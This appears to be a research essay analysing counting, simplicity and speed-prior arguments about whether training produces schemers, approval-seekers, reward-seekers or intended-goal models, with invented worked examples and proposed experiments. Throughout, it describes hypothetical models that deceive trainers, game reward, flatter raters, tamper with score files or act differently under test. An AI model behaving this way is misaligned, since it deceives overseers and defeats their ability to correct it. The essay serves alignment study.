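Carlsmith points out that the argument counts individual models, which differ in their goals, and gives each the same weight, which he doubts is right. One could defend equal weights by supposing that SGD is equally likely to select any of the models, or that it favours some but we don't know which. Neither defence works well if SGD might favour a whole class of models. In his analogy, Bob is going out to eat in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If every restaurant gets the same weight, Bob is ten times as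 likely to eat Chinese food as Mexican. But if Bob prefers one cuisine and we don't know which, we may be inclined to give each cuisine the same weight, which makes the odds even. The number of restaurants still matters a little, because the best of ten is likely to be better than a single one.

Carlsmith also shows how quickly training might overcome a large count. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent can cut the remaining goals at least in half. Selecting a non-schemer then takes only about 100 extra steps, and a large training run may have more than a million. But a step that removes half of the schemers and half of the non-schemers leaves the ratio unchanged, so the extra steps help only if something makes schemers score worse, such as the additional reasoning they have to do.

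Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. Under this argument, a model could become a schemer in many ways and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training would avoid it. The argument still depends partly on how many goals lead to a behavior. For example, Carlsmith doesn't take seriously the possibility that a model would try to score well in training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, since so few goals lead to that. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and worries that it may persuade him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

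One way to turn the hazy argument into an explicit prior is to mix the two ways of assigning weight. Let *w* be the probability that equal weights for individual models are right, in which case nearly all the probability goes to schemers. Otherwise, each of Carlsmith's four classes gets the same weight. The probability of a schemer is then about

*w* + (1 − *w*)/4

This is 25% if *w* is 0 and 62.5% if *w* is 1/2. Carlsmith's overall estimate is also about 25%, but he did not calculate it this way, and it accounts for doubts about whether scheming would be a good strategy. The result also depends on how one divides the classes. Putting the intended goal and the slightly wrong goals in one class raises the minimum from 25% to 33%.

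### Hubinger's count, and why it comes in bits

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares three kinds of model to people who all follow the Bible faithfully. A model with the trainers' goal built in is like Jesus Christ, who already wants what God wants. A model with a pointer to that goal is like Martin Luther, who studies the Bible because he wants to do whatever it says. A schemer is like Blaise Pascal, who cares about something else and obeys because he expects punishment otherwise. Hubinger says there is essentially one Christ. There are several Luthers, because different copies and readings of the Bible would serve equally well, and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything. Specifying a Pascal should therefore take fewer bits than specifying a Christ or a Luther.

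Going from a number of models to a number of bits takes a short calculation. Suppose a family contains 2^*k* goals, each with a description of *c* bits. Under a description-length prior, each goal has a probability of 2^(−*c*), so the family has a total probability of

2^*k* × 2^(−*c*) = 2^(−(*c* − *k*))

The family's joint penalty is therefore *c* − *k* bits. Each doubling of the number of goals saves one bit, and each extra bit in their descriptions cancels one doubling. Here is an invented example:

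| Candidate | Number of goals | Bits for each | Joint penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended-value goal | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Approval-seeker | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Schemers | 2^20 | 45 | 25 |

The intended goal is about 33,000 times as likely as any particular schemer, but the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of getting some schemer.

Hubinger then compares only the simplest goal in each class, which he says is a good approximation under a simplicity prior. This would give the wrong answer in the example, because schemers as a family are 5 bits ahead of the intended goal even though the simplest schemer is 15 bits behind it. The approximation works when a few short goals account for most of a family's probability, but fails when most of it is spread over a vast number of goals of about equal length.

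A family's joint penalty can't fall below zero, because there are only 2^*c* descriptions of *c* bits. Suppose any of the 2^50 concepts in Carlsmith's imaginary world model could be a schemer's goal. Then *k* and *c* are both 50, so it takes no bits to specify that the model has some goal from the list, but still takes 50 to specify a particular one, such as approval. The count can therefore give schemers an advantage of at most 50 bits, the same maximum Carlsmith found when considering only the shortest pointer.

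### A parody about overfitting

In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope test the argument on overfitting, where the outcome is known. A network overfits if it fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. They point out that doing well on new examples requires a fairly specific function, while an overfitting network can do almost anything. There are "more" networks that overfit, so by the strict argument's logic we should expect SGD to select one.

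Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions from problems to answers has about 430 million digits. Requiring correct answers to the training problems shortens that number by only about 4,300 digits. Roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000 of the remaining functions answers more than half of the other problems correctly. Yet real networks learn to solve problems outside the training set.

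The prediction fails because giving every function the same weight makes the answer to each problem an independent random draw. The 992 known answers then provide no information about the next one, however regular they look, so a learner with this prior could never learn to add.

The count also predicts that larger networks will do worse on new data, since they can compute more functions, but wider networks usually do better. Networks can overfit, however. Belrose and Pope describe work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on other data. Many of the resulting solutions had nearly perfect training accuracy but got less than 53% on a test where guessing gets 50%. Some of them lay close to the solution that SGD found by itself, which got 98.5%.

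This is strong evidence against equal weights for functions, and so against the strict counting argument if it relies on that prior. Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails as well, because the same reasoning could have led researchers to give overfitting substantial weight on the grounds that there are "lots of ways" to overfit. Carlsmith replied that this might have been reasonable before the evidence came in. He also doubted that someone who still doesn't know how SGD treats schemers should consider scheming very improbable after learning how SGD treats overfitting.

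His reply has some force, because an overfitting network does badly on new examples, while a schemer does well on them and uses its competence against its trainers only when it sees an opportunity. Whatever keeps SGD from memorising answers, such as a preference for short programs, could still allow it to produce a general planner with the wrong goal. The parody therefore rules out one weighting but doesn't show what the correct weighting would imply about schemers.

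### When unused bits are free

Hubinger replied in the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with an example about points on a straight line. The parody's reasoning would count one way to learn the line and many ways to memorise the points. But a huge number of programs compute the line, because one can pad a short program with comments or other text that has no effect. A count that includes all of these programs favours the line.

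Another commenter illustrated this with a network that can store any program of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. A table of the training data uses half of those bits and leaves 4 million free, so there are 2^4,000,000 versions of it. A simple algorithm uses one kilobyte and leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so there are 2^7,992,000 versions. If every setting of the memory is equally probable, the simple algorithm is 2^3,992,000 times as probable as the table. A uniform prior over memory settings therefore favors short programs, while a uniform prior over functions does not.

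The same count is much weaker evidence against a program that behaves well in training and arbitrarily elsewhere. Such a program needs the simple algorithm and a routine that recognises training, and the free bits can determine the rest of its behaviour. If the routine takes 30 bits, the program has to specify only 30 more bits than one that always behaves well. The count therefore disfavours arbitrary behaviour more strongly when training is harder to tell from deployment.

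Steven Byrnes, commenting on the AI Optimists essay, uses free bits, the bits of memory a program leaves unset, to argue that counting and simplicity are the same argument. A list of goals that begins with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list that contains only "helpfulness", and the text "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program stops after "the goal is", whatever is in the next part of memory becomes its goal. Each bit of memory that a program fixes adds one bit to its penalty, whether one counts versions or measures length, and fixed weights in parameter space work the same way.

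This works only if the unused bits are free. If just one random filling in a million gives a goal that a planner can pursue and that makes it behave well in training, leaving the goal to chance adds 20 bits to the penalty. Byrnes assumes that a planner with almost any goal would behave well in training, because that is the best way to achieve the goal. He accepts that agents trained on simple video games are far from capable of this, and that counting is negligible evidence of danger if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons. Counting also makes long-term planning improbable, since most networks can't do it. Byrnes sets this aside, arguing that anyone asking about the goals of a powerful AI has already assumed that it can plan.

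Zack Davis asks what counting adds once each item has its own weight. Most lottery tickets lose, so a given ticket will probably lose, but this follows only because every ticket has the same chance. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all possible values for its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. Another commenter answered that one can multiply the number of items by their relative probability. The formula *c* − *k* does this. The number of goals determines *k*, but estimating their probability also requires an estimate of *c*, the length of each description.

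### Functions, programs or weights

Hubinger agreed that counting functions is never sound, and said one should count algorithms, including every way of implementing each. He said his own argument had always worked this way. A critic replied that on this reading the claim that there is only one Christ makes no sense, because many weight settings implement the same goal. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the behaviour. Hubinger answered that the talk presented the argument at a very high level. The talk's wording supports both readings, since Hubinger asks how many models each class contains but then draws a conclusion about bits.

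Belrose objected that algorithms are also the wrong thing to count. SGD adjusts the weights of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed. It does not search through circuits of different sizes or through programs for a Turing machine, the idealised computer that theorists use to define description length. On this view, priors over programs and circuits are irrelevant to networks. Hubinger said that he could easily restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size, and Belrose asked for an example.

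Belrose is right that a fixed running time removes the usual reason to penalize time within a single pass. But description length still matters when size is fixed. In the megabyte example, every program fills the same memory, yet the short algorithm has far more versions than the table. It is less clear whether an algorithm that is short in a programming language also leaves many of a network's weights free. The volume experiments suggest that it often does for small networks and simple functions, but nobody has tested this for goals.

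They also disagreed about whether a description-length prior is a form of indifference. Belrose said that favouring short programs exponentially is a substantive assumption. Hubinger replied that it follows from equal probabilities at a lower level. If a machine reads its program from a tape on which each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that the tape begins with a particular program of *c* bits is 2^(−*c*). The prior is therefore uniform over the bits on the tape but very unequal over programs. It also depends on which machine reads the tape, so we still have to choose a language even if the bits are equally likely.

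Belrose and Pope also suggested that the literature on scheming was inspired by Christiano's speculations about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and favours the short ones. No real computer could run it. Christiano worried that one of the shortest programs might simulate a simple universe whose inhabitants would make good predictions in order to influence whoever used the predictions. A commenter under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replied that concerns about scheming are much older than Christiano's posts, and that arguments about trained models don't involve simulated life. But the commenter conceded that people had sometimes drawn on intuitions about the space of Turing machines.

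The claimed reliance is hard to find in the two main texts. Carlsmith mentions arguments of this kind only to set them aside, because he doubts they deserve much weight. Hubinger said Solomonoff induction was not his reason for expecting schemers, and that he had used it only to show what was wrong with the parody.

Hubinger and Belrose still agreed on an acceptable method. Hubinger said he would be happy to count weight settings, but that researchers don't understand the space well enough to do it effectively. Belrose accepted a calculation that uses the distribution from which developers draw the initial weights, but didn't consider it a counting argument because it relies on a known distribution rather than on indifference. Belrose invited Hubinger to make such an argument using the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, but Hubinger had already warned that it is very hard to draw conclusions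 about deception from low-level facts about weights.

### Random goals and random chords

Under the principle of indifference, we give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The AI Optimists essay argues that this seems right for dice only because manufacturers make them so that each face is equally likely. If we apply the principle to the angle at which a die comes to rest, we would predict that dice will usually end up balanced on an edge or a corner. If we apply it to whether an event happens or not, every event has a probability of 50%.

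Bertrand's paradox is a classic example of the problem. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one draws it:

- Choose both endpoints at random. If one is at a corner of the triangle, the other has to fall on the opposite third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
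- Choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius. The point has to lie in the inner half, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle as the middle of the chord. It has to lie within a smaller circle that has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

"A random goal" is ambiguous in the same way. The probability of a schemer is 50% if "schemer" and "not a schemer" get equal weight, 25% if Carlsmith's four classes do, and nearly 100% if every individual goal does.

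A defender of counting might accept this and count ways of measuring the space of goals instead of the goals themselves. Under almost all of these measures, goals that suit humans occupy a tiny share, unless the measure has detailed information about humans built into it. But counting measures requires weighting them too. The count is also weak evidence about the effects of selection. Among all the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, probably only a tiny fraction also produce legs, yet natural selection has produced a great many clever animals with legs. We don't know whether training selects for good goals as reliably as evolution selected for legs, and we can't settle that by showing that good goals are rare.

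Refusing to assign any probability is a hard response to sustain, because anyone who would accept a bet on the outcome at some odds but not at others is using at least a rough probability.

A better response is to look at the process that produces the result. Bertrand's question has one answer once someone specifies how to draw the chord. In training, developers draw a network's initial weights from a known distribution, then run a known algorithm on data they have chosen. The paradox is therefore not an objection to measuring the share of weight settings that lead to each goal, but it is a serious objection to counting goals directly, because nobody knows how a random draw of weights translates into a random draw of goals.

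### Whether a network has a separate goal

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed restricting the principle of indifference to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If one variable explains another, we should assign equal probabilities only to the values of the first and derive the probabilities of the second from them. Belrose and Pope don't accept this proposal, but they think people who worry about schemers rely on something like it. If a network stores its goal in a "goal slot", separate from a general planner, the goal explains the behaviour. One could then count goals without counting behaviours, and the overfitting parody would no longer be a fair comparison.

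The AI Optimists essay calls this picture goal realism and defends an alternative, goal reductionism. On this view, a network learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and a "goal" is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. Belrose and Pope give three main arguments for goal reductionism.

- A separate goal slot is expensive. A planner that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one, and it can't take shortcuts that suit only that goal. Training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts.
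- An explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. Suppose a hospital's planning system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier considers least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Adding more plans wouldn't make the system blackmail the hospital's managers. It would eventually pick something that happens to fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating.
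- Biology doesn't need precise goals. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't produce frogs that aim at flies rather than at small black dots, because snapping at either catches the same flies. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact about what the frog aims at. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

John Wentworth, who developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, replied that evolution shaped whole organisms at once and still produced highly modular ones. He thinks the parody refutes a common but weak counting argument. In the better argument he proposes, networks generalise because they find compressed solutions, and a general search procedure that accepts different goals is a compressed way to solve many problems. Wentworth admits that nobody understands search well enough to formalise this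 argument, and he doubts that current architectures favour such a procedure.

Goal reductionism would weaken the count by reducing *k*. The number of schemers is enormous only if almost any other goal could replace a network's goal without changing its training performance. In a network made of overlapping habits, changing the goal would mean changing many of them, and most such changes would make the network perform worse. Few of its bits would be free, so the family of schemers would be much smaller.

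On either view, seeking approval still differs from telling the truth, because we can define both by behaviour. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at dots behave differently when shown a dot that is not a fly. Similarly, a truthful model and an approval-seeking model give different answers when the rater is mistaken. Belrose and Pope's standard of behaving well in likely situations is reassuring here only if such mistakes are rare or unimportant once people use the model.

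Belrose and Pope conclude that schemers are very unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 0.1%. Rejecting the counting argument can't establish this, since it only removes a reason to expect schemers. A probability of 0.1% is a penalty of about ten bits, which needs separate evidence. They offer some, including deep networks' resemblance to ensembles of shallow ones and their bias toward low-frequency functions, but only briefly.

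### What counting implies about approval

Counting long-term goals makes schemers more probable, but not approval-seekers. To score well without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal, and approval is as specific as truth. In the invented example, schemers have a probability of 94%, while the intended goal and approval have 3% each. If there were 2^30 schemer goals instead of 2^20, the intended goal and approval would each fall to about 0.003% and would still be equally probable. Someone who expects an approval-seeker rather than a truthful model therefore needs a different argument.

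*How likely is deceptive alignment?* contains no counting argument about approval-seekers. Hubinger describes "sycophants", who only want to make their employer happy, but sets them aside to concentrate on schemers. He also assumes that training includes examples that separate what the trainers want from every substitute. For instance, trainers could rule out a model that cares about the stored reward by changing the stored bits and keeping their instructions the same. An approval-seeker would fail whenever such an example exposed a rater's mistake. Hubinger does say that a model is unlikely to care literally about the reward signal, because the signal is complicated to specify, and that the simplest target would probably be something about humans. This favours approval over reward, but the argument is about description length and involves no counting.

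Perhaps one could count flawed proxies instead. Many goals are close to what the trainers meant, though there may be only one that matches it exactly. A model could aim at a rater's first impression, her opinion after an hour's work, the average opinion of many raters, or the verdict of an automatic grader. If there are 64 such goals, and each has as short a description as the intended one, then together they are favored over it by 64 to 1, or 6 bits.

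But the intended goal has variants too. "Tell the truth", "say what a well-informed user would want to know" and "follow the instructions as the trainers meant them" might all be acceptable. With eight acceptable versions, the proxies' advantage falls to 3 bits, or 8 to 1. A commenter similarly objected that a simple formal model of Hubinger's allowed only one non-schemer goal, although many things in a world model might correlate very closely with reward.

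Adding exceptions to a goal makes the list of proxies longer but hardly changes the result. Take the goal "please the rater, except in questions about chess". If there are 2^*m* possible exceptions, it takes *m* bits to specify one and perhaps 5 more to say that there is an exception. Each variant then takes *c* + *m* + 5 bits, so the joint penalty for all 2^*m* variants is *c* + 5. Together, the variants have only 1/32 of the original goal's probability, however many there are. The same exceptions could also be added to truthfulness, which would produce flawed goals unrelated to approval.

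Training also removes many proxies. A model that only tries to sound confident will lose marks whenever a careful rater finds an error. Ratings can eliminate any proxy that departs from the raters' opinions often enough, but not the goal of matching those opinions.

Giving every proxy the same weight would also predict failures that mostly don't occur. "Follow instructions if they are in English" fits a set of English examples as well as "follow instructions" does, as do many similar rules. But as Davis points out, assistants that learned to follow instructions from English examples can follow them in other languages. He also cites an experiment in which an agent trained on video game levels with a coin always at the right-hand edge learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, even though an astronomical number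 of stranger rules would have fitted those levels equally well.

For the coding assistant, moving the coin corresponds to including examples where the rater is mistaken but training still rewards the truth. Trainers can do this only for mistakes they know about. When they miss a mistake, training rewards approval on that example, which counts against the intended goal. Approval may therefore have an advantage over truth because of how the trainers produce the data, or because it has a smaller penalty under a particular prior. Counting the possible proxies doesn't establish either advantage.

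## One case computed under several priors, and where the ranking flips

Either the prior or the training data could make an approval-seeker more likely than a truthful model. Both effects can be measured in bits, so a numerical example can compare them directly. All the bit counts in this example are invented.

### Two flip points

Suppose the coding assistant has a world model that every candidate shares, and each goal adds these costs:

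| Goal | Extra bits | Extra steps per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 900 | 4,500 |
| Approval | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Intended value | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The intended goal takes the most bits to specify, as in Christiano's example, but the fewest steps to compute, because the model only has to look up whether the code runs. An approval-seeker also has to predict what a careful rater will conclude, and a reward-seeker must also work out the resulting score. The example assumes that several kinds of grader contribute to a single score, which makes the score slightly easier to specify than approval.

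The prior combines bits and steps:

cost = bits + β × steps

β, the exchange rate, is the fixed number of bits that the earlier speed prior adds for each step. As before, each bit of difference doubles the odds in favour of the goal with the lower total.

Two goals are equally likely where their costs are equal. For reward and approval,

900 + 4,500β = 1,000 + 4,000β, so 500β = 100 and β = 0.2

For approval and the intended value,

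1,000 + 4,000β = 10,000 + 1,000β, so 3,000β = 9,000 and β = 3

Reward therefore wins below 0.2, approval between 0.2 and 3, and the intended value above 3.

| β | Reward | Approval | Intended value | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Reward |
| 0.1 | 1,350 | 1,400 | 10,100 | Reward |
| 1 | 5,400 | 5,000 | 11,000 | Approval |
| 4 | 18,900 | 17,000 | 14,000 | Intended value |

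The ranking flips abruptly. At β = 2.99, approval is 30 bits ahead of the intended value, which means odds of about a billion to one. At β = 3.01, the odds are a billion to one the other way. Anyone who knew β would be almost certain of the answer, so most of the uncertainty is about β. If someone thinks β lies between 0.01 and 100 and gives each factor of ten the same probability, the overall probabilities are nearly even, at about 33% for reward, 29% for approval and 38% for the intended value.

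### What the exchange rate might be

The form of the time penalty matters as well as its size. Levin's prior adds only the logarithm of the running time, so the three totals are about 912, 1,012 and 10,010 bits. Reward ranks first, and this prior has no adjustable β.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger treats the need to balance speed against simplicity as a weakness of speed priors. A prior on circuit size sets the balance automatically, but he sees no clear reason why that balance should or shouldn't favour honest models.

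He also discusses two contrasting examples from nature. The brain has a great deal of memory but runs slowly, so it can store a fact more easily than it can carry out a long chain of reasoning, which suggests a high β. The laws of quantum mechanics fit on a page but take enormous computation to simulate, so a learner with a low β would find them more easily. Neither example is much evidence about the β of a network trained by SGD.

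Developers' budgets may partly determine the exchange rate. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* points out that if a model takes twice as long per episode, the same budget pays for half as many episodes, so developers have a reason to keep it fast. The post also suggests that researchers could estimate the exchange rate using models close to today's.

A published comparison by Carlsmith implies a surprisingly high β. He weighs a schemer's extra reasoning against its simpler goal by comparing a share of the network's computation with a share of its parameters. If equal shares matter equally, a network with a trillion parameters and 10,000 steps has a β of 100 million, counting one bit per parameter. The intended value would then be favored in the invented example by about 300 billion bits. But a much lower β would be enough for his conclusion about schemers. One estimate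 in Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* is that a simpler goal saves at most 50 parameters. If scheming takes ten extra steps, any β above 5 counts against it.

### If pretraining shortens the intended goal

The figure of 10,000 bits assumes that the network has to specify much of the meaning of language again. Suppose instead that pretraining has already given it a usable concept of what the user wants, so that the intended goal takes only 1,500 bits. Reward and the intended value now tie when

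900 + 4,500β = 1,500 + 1,000β, so β = 600/3,500 ≈ 0.17

Approval never wins, because it beats the intended value only when β is below 500/3,000 (about 0.17), and reward beats approval whenever β is below 0.2. Reward wins when β is below about 0.17, and the intended value wins above that. With the same uncertainty about β as before, the intended value now has a probability of about 69% and reward 31%.

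When the intended goal drops to 1,600 bits, approval no longer ranks first over any range of β. This result depends on the invented assumption that reward takes 100 fewer bits than approval, so it doesn't show that approval-seeking is implausible in general. If the two took the same number of bits, approval would rank above reward at every positive β.

The intended goal could also take far more bits than in the first table. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* warns that the length of the direct translator's description has no known upper limit, so a mixed prior could favor the human simulator unless someone adjusts the balance very carefully. If the intended goal took a million bits, it would beat approval only with a β above 333.

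### Volume as a discount

Several weight settings can produce the same goal, and their probabilities add up. If 2^*v* settings with equal costs all count as approval-seeking, the joint cost of approval is

bits + β × steps − *v*

This is the same subtraction that turned a count of goals into bits, applied to weight settings. Scherlis and Belrose justify such a discount with the bits-back argument from information theory. Someone who transmits a network can choose any of the settings that behave alike, and use that choice to encode part of another message. The bits used for that message don't count towards the network's description.

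Suppose there are 60 independent yes-or-no details that a network could settle either way without changing whether its raters approve. Approval then gets a discount of 60 bits, if the other goals get none. The flip points move to

β = (100 − 60)/500 = 0.08 and β = (9,000 + 60)/3,000 = 3.02

The discount removes more than half of the range in which reward wins, but hardly affects the comparison with the intended value. It matters more after pretraining has shortened the intended goal to 1,500 bits, because approval, which could not win at all without the discount, then wins between 0.08 and about 0.19. Even a 15-bit discount would give approval a narrow range.

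If "1,000 bits" already means that the goal fixes 1,000 two-valued weights and leaves the others free, lowering the figure because of the free weights would count the same volume twice. Only alternatives that the original figure left out should lower it.

### How rater errors override the prior

So far every candidate has fitted the data equally well. Suppose now that a rater marks a correct answer as wrong, and that the mistake is one a good model of the rater would predict. The question has two possible answers, and each model gives 99% probability to the one its goal recommends. The approval-seeker gives the recorded answer a probability of 99%, and the model with the intended value gives it 1%. The intended value's misfit therefore grows, relative to approval's, by

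log₂(99/1) ≈ 6.6 bits

At β = 4 in the first table, the intended value leads by 17,000 − 14,000 = 3,000 bits. Each predictable error reduces that lead by 6.63 bits, so 453 errors eliminate it. If one example in a hundred contains such an error, that takes about 45,000 examples. After pretraining has shortened the intended goal to 1,500 bits, the lead at the same β is 11,500 bits, which lasts for 1,734 errors.

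Christiano pointed out that the human simulator fits flawed labels exactly, because it predicts the labels and not the facts. If developers keep collecting data with such errors, even a small advantage in fit eventually outweighs any fixed prior. But as long as the score depends on the rater's opinion, the errors don't distinguish seeking reward from seeking approval, because both goals lead to the same mistaken answer.

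Random slips count equally against both models, because an approval-seeker can't predict them. The comparison therefore depends on how many mistakes are predictable, and two recent studies of ordinary classifiers suggest that random and predictable mistakes have very different effects in practice. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates that a model's accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points if 3.5% of labels are wrong at random, but by 1.3 points if the same share of labels confuse particular pairs of options.

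*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of 400,000 labelled documents in which errors are common and tend to be systematic. A model trained on the labels learns to repeat these errors confidently. Software that looks for errors by comparing labels with a model's predictions then misses them, so finding them takes human review. The studies show that models learn systematic errors. They don't show that models acquire a goal of pleasing anyone, because these classifiers need not represent the people who labelled the data.

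Trainers can counter this effect by finding mistakes and rewarding the true answer. Each correction counts 6.6 bits against the approval-seeker. With 1,000 uncorrected errors and 600 corrected ones, the intended value's 3,000-bit lead shrinks by 2,652 bits to 348. The corrections count less against a model that seeks the approval of whoever makes them. Christiano therefore suggested training only on comparisons where people are confident that one answer is better, and using the model's own explanations to find out why a confident judgement might be wrong.

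### The same trade-off in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning provides rewards instead of correct answers, so mistakes don't directly cost a fixed number of bits. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, derive a version of the free energy formula for this case. It replaces misfit with regret, which is how far a model's average reward falls short of the best possible. After *n* episodes, the free energy of a region of weights is approximately

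*F* ≈ *nG* + λ log *n*

*G* is the regret and λ is again the learning coefficient. If one solution has a higher regret but a lower λ, it is favoured only until *n* reaches the value at which

*n* / log *n* = (difference in λ) / (difference in *G*)

Suppose mistaken ratings lower the intended goal's reward by an average of 0.001 per episode, but its λ is lower by 2. The formula then favours the intended goal for about the first 19,800 episodes. If its λ is higher, as it would be if following the facts needs more precise weights than pleasing a rater, the formula never favours it.

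Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a network that moves a mouse around an 11-by-11 grid to find cheese. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. The network first moved up or left at random. It then went to the corner, picking up any cheese on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. At each change the regret dropped and the estimated λ rose. Here the intended goal earned more reward than the simpler substitute, so further training favoured it.

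Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that even if the data rewards the intended behaviour perfectly, a simple misaligned solution can be more probable than a complex aligned one until there is enough data. More training helps in that situation, but it makes things worse when the ratings contain predictable mistakes. Both analyses describe an idealised Bayesian learner, not SGD.

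### Comparison with the behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar comparison without numbers. It considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a network trained to judge answers. A motive is maximally fit if no other motive would lead training to strengthen it more. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds:

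- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else closely tied to whether training and deployment preserve their influence. Reward-seekers belong here.
- Schemers want something that they can get only after training has preserved them.
- An optimal kludge is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, with weights that happen to produce the highest reward.

An agent that wanted only the reward model's approval would not be maximally fit, because it would neglect the tests. Approval-seeking would more naturally be one part of a kludge. If the reward is flawed, the intended motives are not maximally fit either. When a test is wrong, an agent that writes the code the user asked for earns less reward than one that satisfies the test. A wrong test corresponds to the rater errors in the worked example. Developers can fix the test or change the instructions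 to ask for what the test rewards.

Simplicity favours reward-seekers and schemers, because one general motive may take fewer parameters than many narrow ones. Counting favours schemers over reward-seekers, and speed does the reverse, as in the earlier arguments. Speed also favours kludges over both, because a habit tied to a context needs little reasoning. In the worked example, speed favours the intended value, but only because that example has no kludge. The intended motives also benefit from pretraining and from documents that make them prominent to the model.

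Adding the omitted kludge can change which function ranks first. If a kludge needs 300 bits for each kind of grader and 500 steps per decision, its total with ten kinds of grader is 3,000 + 500β, which is lower than the intended value's total at every β. Approval then ranks first for β between 0.2 and about 0.57, the kludge ranks first above that, and the intended value never does. With 100 kinds of grader, the kludge's total is 30,000 + 500β and it ranks first only when β is above 40, so the intended value ranks first between 3 and 40.

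Varied training should therefore make kludges less likely, but it may help reward-seekers more than the intended goal. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, treats each attempt at a task as either involving reasoning about reward or not. The rarer such reasoning is at first, the more varied the training environments have to be before it dominates, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability. The result assumes that reasoning about reward gives the model an initial advantage and carries over to new environments at least as well as task-specific skills do. The post proposes experiments to test this but reports none.

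Selection also has less effect if a model never tries the behaviour that a flawed reward favours. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without learning some cheats that would have earned more reward, because they never explored them. Some of the 453 errors in the worked example would therefore not count. Developers' tests add another stage of selection. Developers might offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful, which would expose a reward-seeker, while a schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse.

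Mallen later clarified that the model leaves out much of what AIs could learn from one another after training, as well as reflection, which might be the main source of an advanced AI's motives. The worked example leaves these out too, so it is at best a guide to the goals an AI has when training ends.

### The inputs that matter most

The exchange rate is the most important input in the worked example because its plausible values span many orders of magnitude. Other changes move the flip points by very different amounts. Each row below shows the result of one change to the first table, and approval ranks first between the two values in that row.

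| Change | Reward wins below | Intended value wins above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 3 |
| Intended value takes 20,000 bits | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| Approval takes 800 bits | Never | 3.1 |
| Approval takes 2,000 steps, reward 2,500 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Approval takes 500 steps, reward 1,000 | 0.2 | Never |
| 10,000 predictable rater errors | 0.2 | 25 |

Whether reward or approval ranks higher depends on small differences in bits, but how they compare with the intended value depends on how carefully the raters check the answers. If the raters only skim, approval can be both shorter and faster than the intended value, and then no exchange rate between length and speed would rank the intended value above it.

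Experimenters could put limits on some of these inputs. For the number of bits needed to describe each goal, they could use the upper bound on description length from *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They would train one copy of a pretrained model on examples labelled with what a mistaken rater would say, and another on the same examples labelled with the truth, then calculate the bound for each copy. A difference between the bounds would be evidence of which goal is shorter, but not proof, because the true description lengths could be much lower than the bounds.

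## Testing the predictions on trained models

The priors make different predictions about what a model will do when truth, approval and score conflict. To test them, experimenters can train a model on examples where all three goals lead to the same behaviour, then observe it in cases where the goals lead to different behaviour, such as the missed bug and the editable score file. The priors also predict which changes to training will alter the result.

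| Prior | Prediction | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | The model copies a rater's errors if it already has a short way to represent them | How familiar the errors are from pretraining |
| Penalty on time | Careful checking favours truth, and skimming favours approval | The rater's thoroughness, the penalty per token |
| Penalty on depth | Long reasoning about graders appears in the text, not within a single pass | The number of layers |
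| Parameter-space volume | Repeated runs produce each goal in proportion to its volume | Random seeds |
| Equal weight for every goal | Most runs produce a goal unrelated to the task, and a few counterexamples hardly help | The share of conflicting examples |

Even a clear result may have little to do with the prior. A model might side with its users because pretraining had already inclined it to, so experimenters need to compare it with the checkpoint that training started from. If the training set contains many mistaken ratings, the goals no longer fit it equally well, and a model that sides with the rater may just be following the data. A model that seeks a high score might still leave the score file alone because it never tried editing one in training. A model might also recognise the conflict as a test and choose what it expects the testers to want.

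### Coins, weak supervisors and quirky models

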